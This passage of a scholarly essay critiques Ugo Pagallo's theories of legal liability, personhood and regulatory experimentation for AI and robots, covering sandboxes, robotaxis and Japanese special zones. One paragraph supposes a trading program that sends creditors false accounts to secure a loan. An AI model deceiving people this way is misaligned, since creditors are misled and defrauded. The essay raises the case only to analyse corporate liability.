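Pagallo's example from criminal law adapts a news story. He writes that the Japanese venture capital firm Deep Knowledge appointed a robot called Vital to its board in May 2014 to predict successful investments. Deep Knowledge Ventures was in fact a Hong Kong firm, and Vital was a program for analysing life-science companies, not a robot. Vital was also not a director in law, and the arrangement was legally an ordinary agreement among people to consult a tool. Dmitry Kaminskiy, a partner in the firm, later described Vital as a board member with observer status and explained that the firm would not invest unless the program's analysis supported it.

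Pagallo presents the following case as a projection, so these errors do not undermine it. A board relies on a program's mistaken evaluation, the company fails to raise capital, and the result is a fraudulent bankruptcy. Prosecutors could charge careless directors with a negligence offence, but fraud requires intent, and no director intended to defraud anyone. Pagallo concludes that only the corporation, or perhaps the machine, could face the fraud charge, and that most legal systems would have to change to allow this.

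In this example, it is unclear why the bankruptcy was fraudulent if the program merely made a bad forecast and no human meant to deceive the creditors. The example would work better if the program had sent creditors false accounts because this made a loan more likely. There would then be a deception without a human deceiver, the reverse of the old puzzle about people who cheated vending machines.

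The corporation is the better defendant. Pagallo's later work mentions several ways of finding a company guilty when no single employee is. One is the collective knowledge doctrine, which lets a court add together what different employees knew. Another is the idea of a culpable corporate culture, where the court asks whether the company's practices encouraged or tolerated the offence. This second approach suits the false accounts better, because the employees may have known nothing. Pagallo overstates the obstacle when he writes that corporations cannot be criminally responsible in the civil-law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe. France has allowed corporate criminal liability since 1994, although Germany still does not.

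Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, would allow a machine itself to be charged with a crime. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), he argues that AI technology can meet the law's requirements for awareness and intent, and that criminal liability does not require evil. Defences such as insanity or mistake could then be available to a machine, and courts could impose the full range of punishments on it, including the death penalty, which for software would presumably mean deletion.

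Pagallo replies that if machines ever made decisions like ours in all relevant respects, the legal meanings of "person" and "intent" would change radically, and nobody knows what the consequences would be. A more practical objection is that deleting one copy of a program achieves little if thousands of identical copies are running elsewhere. A regulator could order the company to withdraw every copy without convicting any of them.

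### Contracts made by software

A trading program might malfunction and sell its owner's goods at a hundredth of the market price. On the traditional view, the program is a tool, so its acts are the owner's. She is bound by the sale and cannot object that she never intended it or that the program made a decisive mistake. She can sue the program's maker, but she must prove that the program had a defect while the maker still controlled it and that the defect caused her loss. If the program has since learned from the market, she may find it very hard to prove when the defect arose.

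Pagallo thinks the traditional view misdescribes what the owner did, because she delegated the authority to make contracts without wanting this particular one. He would therefore distinguish between errors, and let her annul the sale if the other side must have known that the program had made an error about something as important as the price.

Pagallo's rule does not specify whose awareness counts when no human is monitoring the system, as a dispute in Singapore shows. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of the trading firm B2C2, and Quoine reversed them. Software had made the trades on both sides, so no human knew of them at the time. In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held Quoine liable for breach of contract.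 Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

For losses that annulment cannot remedy, Pagallo turns to Roman law. A *peculium* was money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave or a son. Slaves were legally things, but they played a crucial part in trade. People who dealt with them could generally sue the master only up to the value of the peculium. A digital peculium would be a fund attached to a machine. If the fund held €50,000 and the machine ran up a debt of €70,000, the creditor would collect €50,000 and lose the rest, and the owner's other property would be safe.

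Such a fund protects creditors only if it is large enough, and an owner has an incentive to keep it small. Roman law partly addressed this by counting assets that the master had fraudulently withdrawn and by making him fully liable for transactions he had ordered. A modern version would also need a minimum size or compulsory insurance. Even then, it would suit contracts better than torts, because a supplier can check the fund and refuse to deal, while a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no such opportunity.

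### Agency without personhood

Pagallo accepts the peculium as a possible model because it gives a machine a limited legal role without making it a person. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, he argues that people on both sides of the debate confuse the two. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality, yet still exercised forms of legal agency. Conversely, young children are legal persons although the law does not hold them to account as it does adults, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui river a legal person. (He adds the Ganges and the Yamuna, but India's Supreme Court had suspended that ruling in 2017.)

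In a separate paper on robot personhood, Pagallo (2018) recommends that policymakers seriously consider new forms of legal agency where responsibility is spread among many people and machines, but he rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future. Robots lack consciousness and the capacity to suffer, which usually count in favour of personhood. He argues that these qualities are irrelevant to agency because the reason for letting a program conclude contracts is economic efficiency.

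Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, went further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They agreed that programs could be legal agents without being persons, but they also treated personhood as a practical matter. Legislators give companies personhood without asking whether companies are conscious. Legislators could give programs a dependent form of personhood, in which humans act on a program's behalf, and perhaps a fuller form if programs became capable enough.

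If efficiency is a good enough reason to grant autonomous systems legal agency, Pagallo has difficulty explaining why they should need consciousness for a kind of personhood that companies have without it. He replies that registries, insurance and funds can make machines accountable without personhood. That may well be right, but the choice then depends on which arrangement works better, and he himself calls the case for legal agency an empirical issue.

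Other critics oppose any legal status for machines. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. A group of AI and robotics experts protested in an open letter in April 2018. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots with no money could violate people's rights without anyone compensating the victims.

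Pagallo is right that agency and personhood are different, but this does not answer the objection, because an underfunded peculium would shield an owner from liability just as well as an electronic person would. Air Canada has already tried to shift liability to its software. In 2024 it suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a bereaved passenger about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

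Legislators have mostly sided with the critics. The European Parliament concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against it. Scholars still discuss the idea, including Mejia (2025), who finds it insufficient to treat AI as a tool, a product or an innocent agent and considers, as one possible alternative, holding AI directly liable as a legal person.

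### Products that keep learning

Suppose the robot that scalded the guest left the factory in good order, then learned in its owner's kitchen to carry hot pans by the shortest route. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the guest had to prove that the robot was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Pagallo pointed out that it was unclear whether a machine's learned behaviour could be a defect. The maker also had a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market. If another company's bad data had caused the accident, that company would not have been a "producer" under the directive.

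The EU adopted a replacement in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Makers are also liable for defects that arise later if the product is still under their control, for instance through software updates. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as a supply of traffic data, can count as a component. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

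This settles much of what Pagallo found unclear in tort by treating robots as products, as Bertolini proposed, without giving them a new legal status. But the defrauded creditors and the owner of the erratic trading program, his other two examples, would get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, and the losses that follow from these. Unless a member state removes it, makers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be generous for a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict.

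In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to help people whose claims depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national law.

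*Whose Robot Is It Anyway* argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate for AI-based robots, partly because people cannot predict or explain the robots' behaviour. It proposes supplementary rules that set levels of care in advance. A court could then compare a maker's conduct with the required level, even if no expert could explain why the robot acted as it did.

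### Social cohesion and risk

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, but a society must also decide how much to delegate to machines. In *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, Pagallo returns to the point he made with Durante about agreement on values, now in terms of social cohesion, meaning a shared set of values and principles. He writes that the more cohesive a society is, the more risk it can accept from AI decisions whose consequences are not fully predictable.

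The phrase "can accept" could describe what cohesive societies tend to accept or what they are entitled to accept. Pagallo uses it in both senses without offering evidence of the tendency or an argument for the entitlement.

Testing the description would require a measure of cohesion, and Pagallo does not propose one. Sociologists often ask whether most people can be trusted, and in the World Values Survey more than 60% of people in Denmark and Norway have said yes, against fewer than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. But when the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 47 countries for a 2025 report, people in emerging economies were considerably more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones. This is a problem for the description if cohesion means general trust, but less of one under Pagallo's own definition, which calls for a narrower measure. Researchers could ask the people affected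 by a particular system which outcomes they would count as bad, and how bad, and then see how much the answers differ. They might find that cohesion varies by system within the same country, with more agreement about insulin pumps, for example, than about parole.

The thesis has a more serious problem as a justification, because the people who agree to a risk may not be the ones who bear it. The Netherlands scores high on trust, yet its tax authority used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Even broad agreement among Dutch voters on preventing fraud could not justify placing the risk of false accusation on families with foreign passports.

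A better argument for linking agreement to delegation is that people who agree on what a good result looks like can recognise a failure and correct it. Patients, doctors and manufacturers all want an insulin pump to keep blood sugar within a certain range, so its mistakes are fairly easy to identify. With a program that recommends parole, people disagree about how to weigh a prisoner's freedom against the risk of another crime, so they may also disagree about whether a given decision was a mistake. Agreement about results reduces the risk itself, provided that the people affected by the system share it and that somebody has the power to switch the system off.

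## Rules for making rules: legal experiments under uncertainty

Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they had understanding. Pagallo adapts the remark in *Even Angels Need the Rules*, arguing that even a nation of angels would need law. His angels are robots that behave perfectly according to their designers' preferred moral theory, and he assumes for the sake of argument that scholars agree on that theory.

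A utilitarian robot would choose the action with the best outcome, but courts often have to consider intentions as well. A Kantian robot would always have proper intentions, but its owner could still owe compensation under strict liability, where intentions are irrelevant. Pagallo is more sympathetic to virtue ethics, in which a robot learns by trial and error what good conduct means in its particular role. The philosopher Keith Abney, who recommends this approach, compares a surgical robot cutting open a patient's chest to a bandsaw trying to do the same, to show how role matters. Abney concedes that shared values become less effective as the people who deal with robots become more numerous and varied.

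Even perfectly considerate drivers who meet on a narrow road need a convention about which side to take. Such conventions can arise without a plan, as Hayek's *kosmos* does, so the need for one does not quite show that virtuous people need a legislature. The case for law is stronger when a convention has to change. In September 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. No driver, however virtuous, could have made that switch alone. Somebody needed the authority to change the rule for everyone at once, and Hart's secondary rules provide that authority.

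### Loopholes and deadlocks

Pagallo identifies two legal problems that would remain even if everyone agreed on the moral questions. The first is a loophole, where people agree that an act is wrong but no rule covers it, as in his example of a fraud that no human intended. The remedy is a new primary rule. The second is a deadlock, where existing rules prevent lawmakers from finding out what better rules would be.

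The deadlock starts when lawmakers, who do not know how dangerous a new machine is, impose strict liability on its owner or maker. This raises the cost of making or using the machine, so fewer are in use and there are fewer records of what goes wrong, how often and at what cost. Insurers then cannot calculate premiums, and courts cannot say what a careful owner should have foreseen. Legislators therefore keep strict liability, because they have no standard of care to replace it with.

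The missing records matter because a short run of accident-free flights leaves the risk very uncertain. Suppose a drone has an unknown probability p of causing an accident on each flight, and it completes n flights without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest risk that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean flights, the risk could still be 3 in 1,000. If an average accident costs €100,000, the insurer's expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to €300 a flight. After 100,000 clean flights, the upper limit falls to €3. Pagallo quotes a study for the US Navy which concluded that people "may paradoxically need to use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". He considers this intolerable in the military and worse in civilian life.

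The argument is weakest at its first step. If a machine does more harm than good, strict liability ought to discourage people from using it. To show that strict liability discourages more testing than it should, Pagallo must also assume that the company that tests first pays for all its accidents while its competitors learn from them for free. This is plausible, but he does not argue for it. Insurers also cover unfamiliar risks fairly often, by charging more and capping payouts.

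### Drones and robotaxis

Pagallo's example of a deadlock is the drone regulation that ENAC, the Italian civil aviation authority, issued in July 2015 and revised that December. He calls it extremely detailed and adapts an old joke about computer security to suggest that the only legal drone would be one switched off, set in concrete and locked in a lead-lined room under armed guard.

He gives no figures for abandoned tests or lost flights. The example also doesn't fit the argument well, because most of ENAC's rules set conditions on permission, such as how high a drone could fly, how close to people, and which flights the authority had to approve. Refusing permission and imposing liability for accidents both reduce the data companies produce, but milder liability would help only companies that are allowed to fly. The EU eventually dealt with the Italian rules through ordinary legislation.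 Common European rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, sort drone flights by risk and require no prior authorisation for the least risky.

Self-driving cars are a better test because Pagallo made a specific claim about them. In *Three Lessons Learned for Intelligent Transport Systems that Abide by the Law* (2016), he wrote that unsettled questions of liability to third parties were the main reason such cars were not yet driving themselves around. Ten years later they are on the roads of many American cities, even though legislators did not settle liability first. Injured people sue under ordinary state law, for negligence or for a defective product. In a product case, circumstantial evidence of a malfunction is sometimes enough. California also requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

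Under these rules, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Quartz (2026) points out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results cover a narrower range of driving than the totals suggest.

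Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. Crashes like this may be weak evidence about Waymo's driving, but they mean that the evidence on deaths is still much thinner than the evidence on injuries.

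The last step of the deadlock has partly held. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its industry prices automated miles differently from human ones. But Waymo still has insurers. It has done safety research with the reinsurer Swiss Re and is preparing its insurance for London and Munich with Allianz Partners. An insurer can negotiate with the operator of one large fleet and inspect its records long before premium tables exist for everybody.

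Liability did not keep robotaxis off the road, contrary to what Pagallo expected. In his defence, American claims often depend on whether a design or a driver's conduct was reasonable, so the companies did not face strict liability in its purest form. Alphabet can also afford the cost of accidents and years of losses, which a start-up cannot. The deadlock may therefore affect which companies develop a technology more than whether it is developed at all.

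### Competition between jurisdictions

In 2017 Pagallo proposed three ways out of the deadlock. One comes from US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Nevada authorised driverless cars on public roads in June 2011, and Pagallo notes that 21 states and the District of Columbia had laws on them by February 2018. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a federal framework in September 2017, but the Senate never did.

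In his dissent, Brandeis was defending an experiment by Oklahoma, which had forbidden anyone to make and sell ice without a licence and so kept a newcomer out of the market. States free to experiment may therefore restrict an industry as well as open it up. They may also compete by accepting more danger. When California revoked the registration of Uber's self-driving test cars in December 2016, the governor of Arizona invited the company in. In March 2018 one of its cars, with a human operator on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe. People in Tempe had borne the risk of a trial from which the rest of the country could learn.

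Pagallo admits that manufacturers who sell internationally may follow the strictest rules everywhere, that the law may fragment, and that the competition is only a provisional way of finding out what the federal rule should be. He does not mention that states can learn from each other only if their results are comparable. The experiment therefore needed a national rule as well as local freedom. In 2021, a US federal agency made comparison easier by ordering companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo times its updates to that reporting schedule.

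His second proposal, "implementation neutrality", concerns how lawmakers draft such rules. A neutral rule may apply to only one technology, but it does not favour one way of building it. A law could require every driverless car to detect a pedestrian in the dark at 100 metres, but it should not require a laser scanner. Pagallo distinguishes this from "technological indifference", which describes rules that apply identically whatever the technology, like those of EU data protection law. Neutrality might have helped with the first electronic money directive, which was drafted with chip cards in mind. It is harder to achieve when a rule's assumptions are too familiar to notice. American vehicle safety standards were long based on the assumption that a car had a steering wheel and someone sitting behind it.

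### Robots on Japanese roads

The third proposal, which Pagallo returns to most often, is the special zone, or *tokku*. Under a law Japan passed in 2002, local governments could propose an exemption from a national rule for their area. If the national government approved the exemption, a committee later assessed whether to extend it to the whole country.

In November 2003 the Cabinet Office approved the first zone for robots, covering Fukuoka prefecture and the city of Kitakyushu. It concerned road traffic law, which required special permission to use a public road as a test site. Between 2004 and 2007 a laboratory at Waseda University tested whether two-legged humanoid robots could walk on public roads there. Pagallo lists later zones and the laws they dealt with: radio law in Kansai (2005), privacy in Kyoto (2008), safety governance and tax in Tsukuba (2011), and traffic law on highways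 in Sagami (2013).

He relies mainly on a 2015 study by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, who argue that without deregulation Japanese law would be a major obstacle to the robot business and to the safety of people living alongside robots. Atsuo Takanishi, a co-author, ran the Waseda laboratory, so this favourable assessment comes partly from people who had used the zones.

The clearest case of a zone changing national policy also comes from Tsukuba. From 2011 people there tried out Segway-type vehicles on pavements, where traffic law normally forbade them, and in 2015 the government allowed such trials throughout Japan. Officials learned that this ban was unnecessary under particular conditions.

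That is useful, but it does not address the deadlock. A few robots under close supervision cannot produce the accident statistics that an insurer needs. Pagallo's list of relaxed laws also omits strict liability, which he had blamed for the deadlock. The Japanese zones removed obstacles to getting permission, so they would have been a good answer to ENAC's drone rules. They would have done little for someone who already had permission to use a robot but feared having to pay damages.

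Pagallo is also too hopeful about what experiments in the zones can resolve. *Three Lessons Learned* presents the zones as a way to approach the dilemma of whether a car should run over pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. No road test can settle that, and Pagallo concedes later in the article that experiments don't guarantee a single right answer, since people may still disagree about the goals of the law after seeing the results.

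### Are these secondary rules?

Pagallo classifies both special zones and competition between states as "rules of change", Hart's name for the secondary rules that deal with amending the law. This is correct for the Japanese law of 2002, which gave officials a power to suspend national rules in one place. But an exemption granted under that law, such as permission for a robot to walk on a particular road, modifies a primary rule because it changes what people may do. The federal duty to report crashes is itself a primary rule, and implementation neutrality is advice about drafting.

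Lawmakers do not learn anything just by having the power to change rules. A minister could open a zone, collect no data and let the exemption lapse. Japan's arrangement worked as an experiment because it included an assessment that could lead to national extension. Pagallo says that secondary rules help lawmakers understand which primary rules they want, but this is true only of those that tie revision to evidence, for example by setting an expiry date or requiring a published review.

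### Middle-out governance

Pagallo found a larger set of secondary rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation must assess the impact of a risky use of personal data before starting it, and in some cases must consult the national supervisory authority. Because these authorities apply the regulation separately in each country, he thought they might discover better practices through competition, much like American states.

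This became the model for what he and his co-authors call "middle-out" governance, which lies between top-down command by the state and bottom-up self-regulation by companies. *On Good AI Governance* (2019) sets out the approach. Pagallo was the first of ten authors on the report, which came from AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. In data protection, legislators lay down principles, organisations decide how to meet them, and the "principle of accountability" requires organisations to prove that they have done so. For instance, a clinic that chooses to encrypt its records must be able to show the regulator why encryption is adequate.

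The report expresses doubt that this model can transfer directly to AI. Data protection law enforces an agreed list of principles, but no such list existed for AI in general. AI also raises questions about discrimination and other rights. Cars, drones and financial services already had their own rules, and companies' internal controls were immature. The report therefore calls for coordinating bodies between state and industry, including a European observatory for AI, and lists special zones and regulatory sandboxes among the tools.

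"Middle-out" describes a position between two extremes but doesn't specify who decides when the two sides disagree. The report also classifies special zones inconsistently, first as bottom-up engagement between scientists and the public and later as a coordination mechanism, although no zone can exist until a government suspends a rule.

It is also difficult to show that the report influenced legislation. AI4People itself claims that its ethical framework, the work of a committee led by Floridi, underpins the process that led to the EU's AI Act, but that framework is an earlier document, from 2018. The Act's sandboxes have a more obvious precedent in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. *On Good AI Governance* cites the British sandbox as an existing example.

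### The AI Act's sandboxes

The AI Act of 2024 defines a regulatory sandbox as a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state originally had to have at least one running by 2 August 2026. Amendments proposed by the Commission in November 2025 and agreed by legislators in 2026 moved this deadline into 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027.

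These sandboxes relax the law much less than their name suggests. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith escapes administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage to third parties. The Act therefore does not change the liability rule at the start of Pagallo's deadlock. The company also receives advice and a report it can later use as evidence of compliance.

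Companies may also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, extendable once by another six. They must register the test, get the authority's approval, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Law enforcement tests do not require consent if asking for it would defeat the test.

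Evidence that sandboxes work comes mostly from finance and concerns investment. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that entered the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than similar firms that had not yet entered. Investors evidently valued admission, but the study does not show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules. Spain started a pilot sandbox for AI before the AI Act's main duties applied. It selected twelve systems in 2025 and used the experience to write compliance guides. A pilot of this size can show which requirements confuse companies, but it is too small to show how often such systems do harm.

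### Bystanders and capture

The most serious objection to experiments in public places is that people nearby cannot refuse consent. Unlike a job applicant, who can decline to let a trial system read her application, a pedestrian has no way to avoid sharing the street with a robotaxi. The AI Act's consent rule does not help her, because it protects participants in a test, not bystanders. Defenders reply that nobody consents individually to human drivers or new bus routes, and that an elected government can accept such risks on the public's behalf. This reply is reasonable when the people exposed can vote out whoever approved the test and will be compensated if it goes wrong.

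This second condition counts against Pagallo's diagnosis. He treats strict liability as the obstacle that experiments should help lawmakers overcome. For a bystander, strict liability is the main reason an experiment might be fair, because the company that hopes to profit from the test also pays for its failures. The robotaxi record suggests that research can continue when legislators relax permission requirements but keep liability rules unchanged.

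Industry capture is harder to answer. Officials who work closely with a few companies may come to see the problem as those companies do, and the first firms admitted can shape the rules for later ones. Publishing the results would help, but under the AI Act the final report on a sandbox project becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Even compulsory reporting depends on honesty. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had kept the power to end the experiment, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the accident.
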